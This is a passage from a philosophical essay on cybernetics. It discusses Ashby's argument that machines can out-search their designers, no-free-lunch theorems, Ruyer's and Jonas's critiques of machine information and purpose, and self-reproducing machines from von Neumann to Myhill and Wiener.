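Every trial takes time, and this is a more serious difficulty. Ashby considered a problem whose answer has 1,000 components, each with 100 possible values. The number of combinations is 100¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 10²⁰⁰⁰. The time needed to go through them depends enormously on how the machine can search:

| Way of searching | Trials needed | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
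| Test every combination | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years |
| Settle each component separately | 100,000 | about 28 hours |
| Rule out half the remaining combinations at each step | about 6,644 | under two hours |

A faster machine would barely change the top row. At a million trials every microsecond, the search would still take about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. The bottom row corresponds to what Ashby called the lower bound, the time it takes just to write the answer down in binary digits. A machine can reach it only if each test can halve the remaining possibilities.

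The first two rows differ like two kinds of combination lock. One opens only when every wheel is right and gives no sign before then, so a thief has to try whole combinations. The other clicks whenever a wheel is set correctly, so he can set the wheels one by one. Ashby thought many social and economic problems at least partly resemble the lock that clicks, because large systems often contain parts that hardly affect one another. He admitted that nobody had explored this properly.

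He gave other reasons for thinking that real searches are shorter than the worst case:

- We can search in a model, which may be much faster than searching in the thing itself. The astronomers Leverrier and Adams found Neptune in a few months with pencil and paper, where a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime.
- In many problems, small changes have small effects. An aircraft designer can often improve a wing step by step for this reason, but the work becomes laborious near critical speeds, where the airflow changes abruptly.
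- Past experience rules out unpromising regions. In a small example of Ashby's, a searcher who wanders at random needs about 3.6 trials to find an acceptable square, and one who knows roughly where such squares lie needs about 2.4.

One of Ashby's estimates shows how misleading a worst case can be. He supposed that each chess player has ten men with six possible moves apiece, and calculated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to examine two moves by each side. His figure assumes that all ten men move at once. In chess a player moves one man per turn, which gives about 60 choices, so the machine would have only about 13 million possibilities (60⁴) to check and would finish in about 13 seconds.

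### The no-free-lunch theorems

The remark that random search does no better on average than systematic search now has an exact form. David Wolpert and William Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well when we average over every possible problem, provided that we don't count repeated tests of the same candidate. Let f be a problem, meaning an assignment of a score to each candidate in a finite set. Let d be the series of scores that a method finds in m tests. Then for any two methods a₁ and a₂,

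Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over all possible f.

A small case with three designs, A, B and C, shows why. Each design either passes or fails a test, so there are eight possible problems, from "all pass" to "all fail". A methodical searcher who tests A and then B finds two failures in two of the eight problems. A cleverer searcher, who tests A and then B if A passed or C if A failed, also finds two failures in two of the eight. If all eight problems count equally, no strategy can change this number, because the result for A gives no information about B or C.

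Bigelow and Wiesner were therefore right that random search does no better than systematic search on average, but systematic search does no better than random search either. Ashby didn't need random search to do better. He needed candidates that the designer had not already picked, and a machine that counted through every combination in order would also supply them. The theorems don't show that a designer must be better than his machine, because over all possible problems the designer's own search methods have no advantage over the vacuum tube.

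The theorems do rule out a search method that is better than others on every kind of problem. A thief who sets one wheel at a time does well only on locks that click, so he has to know, or find out, what kind of lock he has. The short times in Ashby's table also depend on facts about the problem. The designer may build these facts in, or the machine may learn them, as Samuel's checkers program learned which features of a position mattered. But the machine can learn them only if the problems it has met resemble the ones it will meet. Wolpert and Macready's average includes every possible problem, and almost all of these have no pattern to learn. There is little reason to think the problems people care about also lack patterns.

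Ashby therefore seems to be right that a machine can find answers its designer could not. How often it can do so in practice depends on the problem, as he said himself. He ends his 1956 paper by claiming only that the method might work.

### What stays with the designer

In Ashby's scheme, the designer builds S and the channel through which S receives signals about X, connects the parts, and sets the condition that counts as success. The process then runs without him. Of the designer's six tasks, the machine takes over supplying candidates and much of the judging, but it judges by the designer's standard.

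It can be very hard to set this standard well, as Wiener's factory owner found with his bottles. Ashby suggested we might ask for an organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed people, fewer than 10 violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. A government could meet the unemployment target by putting the unemployed in prison. S would come to rest at the first stable arrangement that met all three conditions, however miserable it was in other ways, because S responds only to those conditions.

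The channel can also give S a false signal about crime. If the police stop recording violent crimes, the signal improves as much as it would if the crimes stopped. Ashby's proof assumes that S receives the right signal only when the condition holds, so the designer has to guarantee this too. The designer should also run the search in a model first, because a machine connected directly to the economy would try out its random arrangements on the people living in it.

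The argument is therefore strongest where a solution is much easier to recognise than to find. Anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, and anyone can see that a lock has opened. It is much harder to tell whether an economic plan will turn out well in thirty years, and a machine can't select for something that nobody can test. *the legend of john henry's cerebellum*, a blog post that applies Ashby's paper to language models, concludes that everything depends on how efficiently the evaluator tells good from bad.

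A machine might also choose the condition, using a second selector to pick one out of many, but that selector would need a condition of its own, which raises the question of how that one was chosen. The series might end with a person or with something that nobody chose, as in natural selection, where some animals leave more descendants than others without anyone having set this as a goal. Ashby saw a very close formal similarity between Darwinian selection and his own machine.

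By 1962 Ashby had gone further, writing that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection", in a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web reproduces. By this standard a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has selected the bottom, which shows that selection doesn't require a person. But a clock that has run down is also in equilibrium, and we wouldn't say it has solved a problem. A machine's equilibrium is useful to us only if a person, or a process like natural selection, has arranged for the machine to settle in good states.

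*W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a page in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebooks, points out that Ashby overstated his case when he wrote that all isolated determinate systems go to equilibrium. Some chaotic systems without friction wander through practically all the states open to them and never come to rest.

### Whether a machine can organise itself

Ashby also changed his account of machines that reorganise themselves. In *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, Ashby (1947) opposed the common view that a machine cannot both be determinate, with each state fixing the next, and spontaneously change its own organisation. He noted that the nervous system appears to do both. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) credits him with coining the term "self-organizing system" to make this point. But in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, Ashby (1962) denied that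 a machine can, strictly speaking, change itself from a bad organisation to a good one. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, quotes his conclusion: "No machine can be self-organizing in this sense."

The later argument turns on what "organisation" means, and Shalizi's page sets it out clearly. With a little notation it goes as follows:

1. The organisation of a machine is the rule f that takes each state to the next, so that the state after x is f(x).
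2. To organise itself, the machine would have to replace this rule with another.
3. Suppose that the choice of rule depends on the machine's own state. Write h(x) for the rule number that goes with state x. The next state is then f₍h(x)₎(x), which depends only on x. We can call it F(x), and F never changes. The machine had a single, more complicated rule all along.
4. Suppose instead that an outside input changes the rule. Then the organisation does change, but the machine has not changed it by itself.
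5. If we count the source of the input as part of the machine, we are back at step 3.

The homeostat fits this description. Someone who watches only the needles will find that the rule governing them changes whenever the relay steps, but someone who also takes account of the relay and its table of random numbers will find a single rule that stays the same. This makes the papers of 1947 and 1962 easier to reconcile. Shalizi reads the earlier paper as showing how a machine's organisation can *appear* to change when the values of some of its variables jump. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of the 1962 paper, likewise traced the homeostat's reorganisation to its randomising upper level rather than to any inborn tendency to change itself.

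The argument is valid, but step 3 applies to anything that obeys fixed laws. If human brains obey fixed laws, then a woman who teaches herself Greek has not reorganised herself either, since the same laws of physics govern her before and after. So Ashby's argument alone cannot show that machines depend on an outside organiser in a way that people do not.

As Shalizi remarks, most people who talk about self-organisation also mean something else by it. Gershenson and Heylighen show in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that the same system can appear to organise or disorganise itself, depending on the level at which an observer describes it.

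When a machine seems to improve itself, it is still useful to ask which part of it, or which thing outside it, is making the changes. Ashby answered that a machine can look self-organising only if it is coupled to another machine, and that the first can then be self-organising within the larger whole. The other machine need not be a person. For the needles of the homeostat, it was a relay that stepped through random numbers. Ashby had no further part once he had decided that the needles should rest in the middle and had wired the relay to keep stepping until they did.

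## Where information and purpose come from

Raymond Ruyer and Hans Jonas were more interested in what a designer like Ashby does before he switches the machine on than in the search that follows. Within about a year of each other, both argued that cybernetics relies on the human mind it is supposed to explain, Ruyer in the case of information and Jonas in the case of purpose.

### Ruyer's conservation of information

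Ruyer published *Cybernetics and the Origin of Information* in 1954 and revised it in 1967. An English translation came out in 2024. In MSCP's 2023 course outline, *Raymond Ruyer's Cybernetics and the Origin of Information*, Ashley Woodward, one of the translators, described the book as the first sustained philosophical response to cybernetics. He also credited it with a deep but hidden influence on Simondon, whose criticism of cybernetics took a different direction.

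Ruyer had no quarrel with the machines themselves. He objected to the theory that people are machines of the same kind. The philosophy newsletter footnotes2plato, in *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*, quotes the main passages, which start from something Wiener had admitted. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. No operation that a machine performs on a message can increase the information the message carries from its source.
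2. So a machine can store, copy, route or amplify information, but it cannot originate any.
3. Connecting machines to one another does not help, because each of them only passes on what it receives.
4. Messages exist all the same, so something other than a machine must have created the information in them.
5. People compose messages. If people were machines of this type, they could not do so.
6. So people are not merely machines of this type, and a conscious mind stands at the origin of every message.

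Ruyer called the first two steps the conservation of information and compared them to a law of mechanics. A computer, he wrote, "can no more freely create information than a simple machine can freely create work." An information machine that supplied its own messages would therefore be like a perpetual motion machine. He thought a telephone receiver could not start talking by itself, and static sent down the line could not be expected to turn into a message on the way. He compared expecting this to setting out across the ocean in a boat with no engine, hoping that the water molecules would happen to hit the stern harder than the bow.

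Ruyer called the mind's part in communication "framing". One person starts the process by wanting to say something, another ends it by understanding, and the machinery works in between. Gagnon (2013), in *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique*, adds that Ruyer was struck by a difference between the sender and the receiver. The less the receiver expects a message, the more it informs him, but the sender knows what she means and finds nothing improbable in it.

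### Shannon's measure and the data processing inequality

Whether the argument works depends on what "information" means in each step. The first step is a mathematical claim about a quantity that Claude Shannon defined in 1948. If a source sends message x with probability p(x), its information in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A source that chooses among eight equally likely messages produces 3 bits of information per message. The formula does not depend on what the messages mean. If yes and no are equally likely, the answer carries one bit whether the question is about a cup of tea or a prisoner's reprieve. Shannon intended this, and *Control Information Theory* quotes his remark that the meaning of messages is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". By this measure, a string of random letters carries more information than a sentence of equal length, since each letter is harder to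 predict.

The exact form of Wiener's admission is now called the data processing inequality. It uses a second quantity, the mutual information I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is how much uncertainty about X disappears, on average, when someone learns Y. Suppose that X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, and that Z depends on X only through Y. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

In words, nothing that anyone does to a signal can make it tell us more about its source than it did already. The proof takes one line. We can count what Y and Z together tell us about X in either order:

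I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The second term on the left is zero, because Z adds nothing about X for someone who already knows Y. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;Y).

Suppose a traveller telephones to say which of eight equally likely towns he is in, four in the north and four in the south. The line is bad, and the clerk who answers hears only that the town is in the north, so he has learned one of the three bits needed to identify it. He then picks a northern town at random and writes its name in a logbook. The entry looks much more informative than what he heard, and as a source of town names the clerk does produce three bits. But a reader who knows the clerk's habits still learns only one bit about where the traveller is, and the name will be wrong three times out of four.

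So Ruyer was right about relays. His principle also fits the way language models deteriorate when they are trained on text from earlier models, the subject of a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that footnotes2plato cites. If each model learns about human writing only from the output of the one before, it can't recover what the previous one lost.

### What the inequality allows

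The inequality limits how much we can learn about one source from a signal when the signal is our only access to it. A machine can escape this limit if it has another way to learn about the source.

Suppose the clerk also hears waves breaking in the background, and only one northern town is by the sea. He now knows where the traveller is and has all 3 bits. Nobody sent him the sound of the waves, and a device that recognised surf could have used it equally well. I think Ruyer's comparison with perpetual motion works against him here. A ship does need coal or oil to cross the ocean, as he pointed out, but no mind made the coal. Under the law of energy conservation, an engine must get its energy from outside, but the source need not be a person. If information behaves the same way, a machine needs an outside source of information, which could be the sky viewed through a camera.

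A machine can also produce something useful by calculation alone without violating the inequality. The number 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. By Shannon's measure, the two factors add no information to the number, since they follow from it. But someone who has only the number and needs the factors still has to calculate them. Lovelace's defenders overlook this difference between having the premises and knowing what follows from them.

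Information can also come from selection. Ruyer's static can't become a message from the person at the other end of the line, because it has no connection with what she wants to say, but much useful structure isn't a message from anyone. When an engineer's computer varies a wing's shape at random and keeps the shapes that give more lift in a wind tunnel, the result contains information about air. That information came from the tests, as in Ashby's argument that a machine can exceed its designer.

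Gagnon (2024), in *Ruyer and his Elements towards a Metaphysics of Information's Origination*, a review of the translation, summarizes Ruyer's answer to this: the machine selects among given possibilities and does not invent them. On Ruyer's view, a mind must already have a pattern in view before it can sort anything into it. This describes the homeostat well, since its settings came from a ready-made table. The wing is a the harder case, because nobody may ever have thought of its shape, unless "given" means only that the shape was possible. In that sense, every human invention is also a selection among given possibilities.

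footnotes2plato takes the reply further and applies it to natural selection, which can sort only among variants "that already strive", and so presupposes the purposes it is supposed to explain. I doubt this. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let an enzyme copy a virus's RNA in one test tube after another. Shorter strands, which the enzyme copied faster, took over. The strands differed in how fast they were copied, and selection needed nothing more than that. Spiegelman did choose when to move the mixture to the next tube, but he didn't design the short strands, and it would be odd to say that they were trying.

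### Where the human sender gets it from

If information were always conserved, people could not create it either, so Ruyer needs a reason to exempt them. Samuel had the same difficulty when he made the human will an exception to his rule that whatever comes out must have been put in.

Ruyer's reason was that consciousness is different in kind from a mechanism. He explained why in *La lecture et ses implications* (Ruyer, 1966), a short paper on reading. A scanner reads a page point by point, and each point stays separate from the others. If human sight worked only like that, a second, inner eye would have to scan the image in the brain, a third would have to scan what the second saw, and so on without end. He concluded that at some stage a reader must be aware of the whole field at once. He gave the example of playing cards. Shuffling increases their disorder, but if they lie face up on a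 table, he can see where each one is and put them back in order whenever he likes.

The regress shows that there can't be an endless series of inner eyes, but not that the last stage must be conscious, because a mechanism can respond to a whole pattern without a further mechanism to look at it. The lock of a safe, for example, opens only when all the letters are right. Ruyer considered this example and replied that the lock no more reads its code than a front door recognises a key. I think he is right about locks, but his argument then rests on the claims that reading involves understanding and that locks don't understand, rather than on the regress or on conservation, and many people would have granted him those claims at the start.

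Ruyer did not think the individual mind was the final origin either. In a passage that footnotes2plato quotes, he wrote that the "I" is neither an absolute origin nor a simple organ of transmission. A speaker begins with what he called a theme, a vague sense of what she wants to say, and finds the words afterwards. The themes belong to a realm of ideal possibilities outside space. According to Gagnon's review, Ruyer hoped that the criticism of information theory might lead to "something like a new theology". The realm of themes protects the conservation principle by giving information a source, but nobody can measure what that source supplies. A reader who doesn't already believe in the realm could as easily conclude that the principle is false for brains.

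François Bonsack raised a related objection at a symposium at Royaumont in 1965, where he criticised the idea that only human beings originate information. Gagnon partly agrees, because the idea seems to imply that the world cannot sustain order without a human being to impart it. But there was plenty of order before there were people. Ruyer's wider philosophy, in which every organism has some primary form of consciousness, avoids this implication better than his remarks about telephones do.

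### What Ruyer thought machines would fail at

Ruyer also made predictions about machines that turned out to be wrong. According to Woodward's *Raymond Ruyer Test Drives a Tesla*, Ruyer found it difficult to imagine machines succeeding at crosswords, translation or chess.

Ruyer's paper on reading gives one of his reasons. A French postman who sees a letter addressed to "Meurte-et-Moselle" knows at once that it is for the department of Meurthe-et-Moselle, although an "h" is missing. Ruyer thought a reading machine would reject the whole word because it matches nothing in its memory. This was true of a machine that looks for exact matches. But a program can count how many letters it would have to change to turn the word into each name on its list, and pick the name that needs the fewest changes. Here it would pick Meurthe-et-Moselle, which needs only the added "h". Ruyer assumed that only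 awareness of the whole word could explain how people read past such errors.

He did better with cars, describing how radar or photoelectric cells might guide the steering, which Woodward considers close to how the technology works. But he doubted that a driver would ever be able to press a button marked "maximum speed according to the circumstances" and leave the rest to the machine. He thought engineers might approach that goal without reaching it. Woodward, writing shortly before the translation appeared, thought the latest Tesla would not have changed Ruyer's mind, since the company told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The Tesla example supports Ruyer less than it seems to, because other companies carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel.

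Woodward thinks Ruyer's framing still holds. Ruyer imagined people who feared that cars would first steer themselves, then choose routes a guidebook recommends, and finally go exploring to decide for themselves which roads are scenic. He called such fears childish. Woodward points out that software could now rate roads by some measure of beauty, so most of the sequence has become easy to imagine. The absurd part is the idea of a car going for a drive because it enjoys the view. People still decide what machines are for and are satisfied or dissatisfied with the results, and he sees no sign that machines want anything.

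This claim is more modest than the conservation of information, and better. It also has little to do with information. If a car finds a beautiful road its owner never knew about, he learns something new, whether or not the car wanted him to. Petitpierre (2024) likewise sees intention as the limit of cybernetics, arguing that it replaces intention with self-correction and so cannot explain how a mind first forms one. To assess that argument, we need to know what the cyberneticians meant by a purpose.

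### The 1943 definition of purpose

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave their definition in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). It grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, as *The Birth of Cybernetics* recounts, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between an actual and an intended state.

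The definition has several parts:

- Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. A soaring bird, which uses the energy of the wind, is passive in this sense.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event.
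- Purposeful behaviour is teleological if feedback controls it, so that the remaining distance from the goal corrects the movement as it goes on.

The paper's definition of purpose does not include feedback, although people often say it does. A snake that strikes at a frog has a goal, but it strikes too fast to correct its aim on the way.

The three authors admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and defended the idea of purpose by appealing to experience. When we decide to drink a glass of water, we choose to drink, not to contract particular muscles. Among machines, they argued, a clock has no purpose because it runs towards no particular final condition. A gun can serve someone's purpose, but it does not itself seek a goal. They called a torpedo that seeks its target intrinsically purposeful.

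The American philosopher Richard Taylor attacked nearly all of this in 1950. In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that he seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their earlier paper, and complained that he had offered no account of purpose of his own. Taylor admitted this in his rejoinder but thought fundamental questions remained. One difficulty for the definition is that a man can search his pockets for a key he has left at home. His behaviour has a purpose, but there is no key in his pockets for him to reach a correlation with.

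### Jonas on serving a purpose and having one

Jonas published "A Critique of Cybernetics" in the journal *Social Research* in 1953 and later included a version in his book *The Phenomenon of Life*. He thought people can hardly resist describing human abilities in terms of the machines that replace them, and then describing the machines in terms of those abilities. People had applied the word "purposeful" to machines and then used its machine sense to describe humans.

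His main objection was that the 1943 paper confuses serving a purpose with having one. A hammer serves the purpose of driving nails, and it is the carpenter who has that purpose. Adding feedback makes a tool better at serving, because it can now correct its own errors, but this doesn't turn the user's purpose into the tool's. Jonas then gave an account of what having a purpose requires:

1. A being has purposes of its own only if something matters to it.
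2. Things matter to a being only if it has needs.
3. A living thing has needs because it must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings in order to exist at all. If this metabolism stops for good, the organism dies.
4. A machine exists whether it is running or switched off, so its running is not something it needs.
5. So a machine has no purposes of its own, however well it serves those of other people.

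Jonas also thought that the diagram of a feedback loop, which connects a sensor to a motor, leaves out desire and fear. In an animal, perception leads to movement because the animal wants or fears what it perceives. A wolf that has just eaten may ignore a sheep it can see. An engineer could easily add a hunger gauge between the sensor and the motor, so the wolf's indifference alone does little to distinguish animals from machines. Jonas's point must be that the gauge would measure nothing the machine cares about.

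### A governor, a torpedo and a bacterium

The governor of a steam engine has a goal by the 1943 definition, if we stretch "correlation with another object" to cover keeping an engine at a set speed. Both critics can easily account for this case. The governor passes information about the speed to the valve and adds none, as Ruyer would expect. The even speed matters to the mill owner, not to the governor, which would hold a speed that ruined the cloth just as steadily and be no worse off.

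The target-seeking torpedo is a harder case for Ruyer. It picks up the sound of a ship's propellers and follows the ship through turns that the crew who fired it know nothing about. The information that steers it comes from the target, though nobody is sending it a message. The crew contributed the decision to sink the ship, which is framing in the sense of purpose.

Jonas's distinction fits the torpedo well, as decoys show. In the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to attract German acoustic torpedoes. A torpedo that reached a noisemaker had achieved a definite correlation in space with a source of noise, which we may interpret as success by the 1943 definition. To call it a mistake, we have to mention what the navy that fired the torpedo wanted, and we can't tell from the torpedo's behaviour which description is right.

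A honeybee usually dies after stinging a person, and salmon die after spawning, so living things sometimes aim at what destroys them. Jonas therefore can't treat the fact that a successful torpedo blows itself up as further evidence that it has no interest in its own existence.

A bacterium such as *E. coli* finds food by the kind of trial and error that Ashby studied. It swims in a straight line for a second or so, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its receptors in effect compare the concentration of food now with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and it tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards the food. An engineer could build a small submarine that worked in the same way.

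The bacterium can also be fooled into swimming towards some chemicals that resemble food but that it can't digest. We can call this a mistake without mentioning anyone else's wishes, because a bacterium that feeds only on decoys will starve. I think this difference from the torpedo is the strongest evidence for Jonas's view. It doesn't show that the bacterium feels hungry. Jonas attributed some kind of inner concern to even the simplest organisms, but the argument from decoys doesn't depend on that.

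The bacterium poses a different problem for Ruyer. It responds to information about its surroundings, and its ancestors did so for billions of years before anyone composed a message. If he says that it has a primitive consciousness of its own, then information can originate without a human being, and we need a way to tell which things have this consciousness other than checking whether they are alive.

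### The cybernetic reply

The cyberneticians said surprisingly little about where a system's goal comes from. *The Things We Do*, a later book on feedback and behaviour, notes that "purpose" appears in the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* only because of purpose tremor, a medical condition. In a car's cruise control, the goal comes from the driver, who sets the signal that represents the desired speed and guides the engine.

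A second loop could set the first loop's target, for example by lowering the target speed when fuel runs short. But the series of loops has to end somewhere, as Ashby's series of selectors does. In an animal, it ends at conditions such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within limits for the animal to survive. Natural selection set these limits without anyone choosing them.

This suggests a better reply to Jonas than the 1943 definition gave. The needs Jonas describes are conditions that a system must keep within limits to go on existing, and a system can do this by feedback. Wiener held that organisms and the newer machines were "precisely parallel" in their attempts to control entropy through feedback (the passage is reproduced at organism.earth), and he described living things as patterns that perpetuate themselves. He did not specify in that description what the pattern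 is made of. So a machine that had to find its own energy and replace its own worn parts, and that fell apart for good when it failed, would have needs by Jonas's own test.

Jonas could answer that these needs would still belong to the human engineer who gave them to the machine. But where a need came from doesn't settle whose it is. A child's hunger is its own, even if the parents had the child because they wanted someone to take over the farm.

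He could also insist that the machine would feel no concern about falling apart. That may be true, but he can't observe concern in a bacterium either. He infers it from how the bacterium lives. If he would not make the same inference about a machine that lived the same way, then metabolism was never his real reason, and he would have to explain what his real reason was.

I think the reply defeats the claim that no machine could have purposes of its own. But it doesn't show that the machines the cyberneticians pointed to had any. The homeostat was in no danger when its needles swung off centre. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low looks more like an animal, but if it gets stuck under the sofa and runs flat, it will still work when its owner finds and recharges it months later. (Some bacteria can form spores and lie dormant for years, so the line between organisms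 and machines is less sharp than Jonas made it.) To have needs in his sense, a machine would have to build and maintain much of itself, as organisms do.

A machine without needs can still take over a large part of the designer's work. The computer in the wind tunnel supplies and evaluates wing shapes, although it doesn't care whether anything flies. According to Jonas's argument, it can't set the goal in the sense of wanting something for its own sake. But a machine can already set goals in the weaker sense of working out what to aim at next to get what its owner asked for, just as the torpedo changes course without orders from the crew.

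## Machines that build machines

Immanuel Kant denied that a machine could build or maintain itself. In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790, English translation 1914), he compared a watch with an organism. One wheel of a watch moves the other wheels but does not produce them. A watch also cannot make other watches out of raw metal, replace a lost part or repair itself. Organisms can produce their own parts, reproduce and repair themselves. A tree, for example, grows its leaves, and the leaves feed the tree. Kant concluded that the cause of a watch lies outside it, in a maker with an idea of the whole, whereas an organism has a formative power that it passes on to the matter it takes in.

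The ability to repair itself does not guarantee that an organism or machine can reproduce, or vice versa. A mule's wounds heal, but it almost never breeds. The first self-reproducing machine to be designed in detail could not repair itself.

### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann worked on the problem from the late 1940s to answer an argument that machines must degenerate from one generation to the next. A machine that makes another must contain both a full plan of its product and the equipment to carry out the plan, so it apparently must be more complicated than the product. *Theoretical Background*, the historical part of a NASA report on self-replicating factories, gives the example of an automated assembly line, which can make a car, though no number of cars could make an assembly line. Organisms are a counterexample, since simple ones have had complicated descendants.

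He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and devices for joining and cutting. Write φ(X) for a coded description of a machine X. The design has four components:

- A constructor, A, reads any description φ(X) and builds X from the surrounding parts.
- A copier, B, duplicates any description without carrying it out.
- A controller, C, switches the other two on and off in the right order.
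- The description φ(A + B + C) covers all three of these units.

Reproduction then takes three steps, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, sets out in this order:

1. C starts B, which makes a second copy of φ(A + B + C).
2. C starts A, which follows the description and builds a new A + B + C.
3. C ties the new machine to the second copy and releases it.

The result is another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), which can do the same. None of the three units can reproduce by itself, because A only builds what a description specifies, B only copies, and C only operates the other two.

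Von Neumann's machine uses its description twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy. The description covers only A, B and C. B gives the offspring its own description by copying the marks, whatever they mean, so no description has to contain itself. This answers an old objection that if a machine needs a complete description of itself, and the description is part of the machine, then the description must contain a description of itself, which must contain another, and so on without end.

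The same trick works in English, as in this instruction: Print the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who obeys it prints the whole instruction again, although the quoted words do not include the quotation itself. Cells also use their description, the DNA, twice. They read it to make proteins and copy it for the daughter cell. Von Neumann worked out this logic several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

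A machine can also reproduce without a stored description. *Theoretical Background* reports that Richard Laing showed in the 1970s how a machine could send a small analyser over its own body to record each part and its position, and then build a copy from the record. If a girder in the parent were bent, the offspring of Laing's machine would inherit the bend, whereas the offspring of von Neumann's machine would get a straight girder because the stored description still specifies one.

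Von Neumann later turned from floating parts to a grid of square cells, which he could treat with full mathematical rigour. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its current state and those of its four neighbours. He left the manuscript unfinished, and his editor Arthur Burks completed the design. The machine on this grid can reproduce, but it can hardly repair anything, including itself, because it has no general way to detect the state of a damaged cell.

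### Changed descriptions and the threshold of complexity

Now suppose the description covers an extra device D, which the parent lacks. The parent (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) builds (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D), so the offspring has one more working part than the parent. This refutes the argument from degeneration. The offspring follows the same description, however, so it builds only another machine like itself.

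Further change requires a change in the description. If a random error alters the part that describes D, the next machine carries a different device, D′, and so do all its descendants. An error in the part that describes A, B or C usually makes the next machine sterile. Random errors are therefore mostly harmful, as mutations are in organisms, but some persist. This partly answers the objection to Butler's clover, that a bee only carries pollen whereas engineers think up new engines, because in von Neumann's design the variation arises in the machine's own description and no engineer has to think of it.

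Variation produces different machines, but nothing in the design tests whether D′ is better than D. If parts became scarce, machines that reproduced faster would crowd out the others, which might favour a smaller D, or none at all, over a useful one. *Theoretical Background* notes that von Neumann said little about whether such a line of machines could keep improving.

Von Neumann argued that a machine below a certain threshold of complexity can make only machines simpler than itself, while one above it can make machines as complicated as itself or more so, and the process may become explosive. The reason resembles one Turing had given for computers. Once a machine can follow any description, it no longer has to be more complicated than what it builds, because a longer description can supply the extra complexity. In lectures in 1949, von Neumann guessed that the threshold lay at millions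 of parts. He admitted that he had no proper measure of complexity, which he thought of as the ability to do difficult things, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as a part.

Copying is possible below the threshold. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* stresses that von Neumann considered mere replication trivial, since crystals replicate too, and was looking for the logical requirements for evolution by inherited variation. In 1984 the computer scientist Christopher Langton designed a loop of only 86 cells that copies itself on a grid but cannot build anything else.

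### Myhill's improving descendants

In 1964 the logician John Myhill proved that a machine can have an endless line of descendants, each better than its parent. He thus showed that a longer description need not come from random errors or from a person who intervenes in each generation.

Each machine in the line has a set of axioms and can prove the theorems that follow from them. A child is "better" than its parent, in a narrow sense, if it can prove every theorem the parent can and at least one more.

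Gödel's incompleteness theorem gives a simple way to build such a line. A consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and that a machine can list, cannot prove its own consistency. So a parent with axioms Tₙ gives its child the axioms

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + "Tₙ is consistent".

If the first axioms are true, so are all the later ones, and each child proves something that its parent could not. The parent writes the new axiom by following a mechanical rule, which requires no insight. The rule has a finite description, and every child inherits it.

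This refutes any general claim that machines must produce inferior machines, but it is weak evidence that they can develop in the way engineers want. The descendants don't become faster or better at finding proofs, and the extra theorems may interest nobody. All of the improvement also follows from a rule in the first machine. Someone who knew that rule could build a single machine that did a little of each descendant's work in turn and proved everything that any of them would ever prove. Gödel's theorem applies to this machine too, so no machine in the endless line ever proves that all the line's axioms taken together are consistent, although they are. Software that rewrites itself needs a more useful measure of improvement than whether it can prove more theorems.

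### Wiener's copying machine

Wiener proposed a different method in *God and Golem, Inc.* He cared about how a machine transforms messages, so a copy has to respond to every input as the original does, but it does not have to look like the original. He called such a copy an operative image. A printed circuit is an example, since it is both a picture of a circuit and a working one.

Suppose there is a "black box", a stable electrical machine whose inner structure nobody knows. Next to it stands a "white box", a bank of standard circuits whose outputs can be mixed in any proportion. The copying goes as follows:

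1. The black box and all the standard circuits receive the same random electrical noise. Over time the noise comes close to every possible message, so the output shows how the black box responds to anything.
2. For each standard circuit, a device multiplies the circuit's output by that of the black box and averages the product over time.
3. The average sets a dial that controls how much this circuit contributes to the mixture.

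The standard circuits have outputs g₁, g₂ and so on, and are chosen so that the average of gₘgₙ is 1 when m = n and 0 otherwise. If the output of the black box is f = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …, then the average of f·gₙ is aₙ, the correct setting for the dial.

Wiener conceded that this seems at first to require a person to read the averages and turn the dials, but he answered that it is easy to make the readings set the dials directly. The white box can then be copied in turn, and the new copy inherits any errors in the white box, so Wiener's scheme has both variation and inheritance.

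But Wiener's method copies behaviour into a box that somebody has already built. The copy also lacks the noise generator, multipliers and averaging devices needed to make further copies, so copying continues only while somebody keeps supplying these and new blank boxes. Wiener compared the blank box to the nutrient medium around a gene, which takes on the gene's form. A gene also needs a good deal of machinery, but an organism's genes describe that machinery, as von Neumann's description covers the constructor. Wiener claimed only an existence proof and said that there were other methods, but the process he proved possible is closer to training a blank machine than to building one.

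### Closure and the lunar factory

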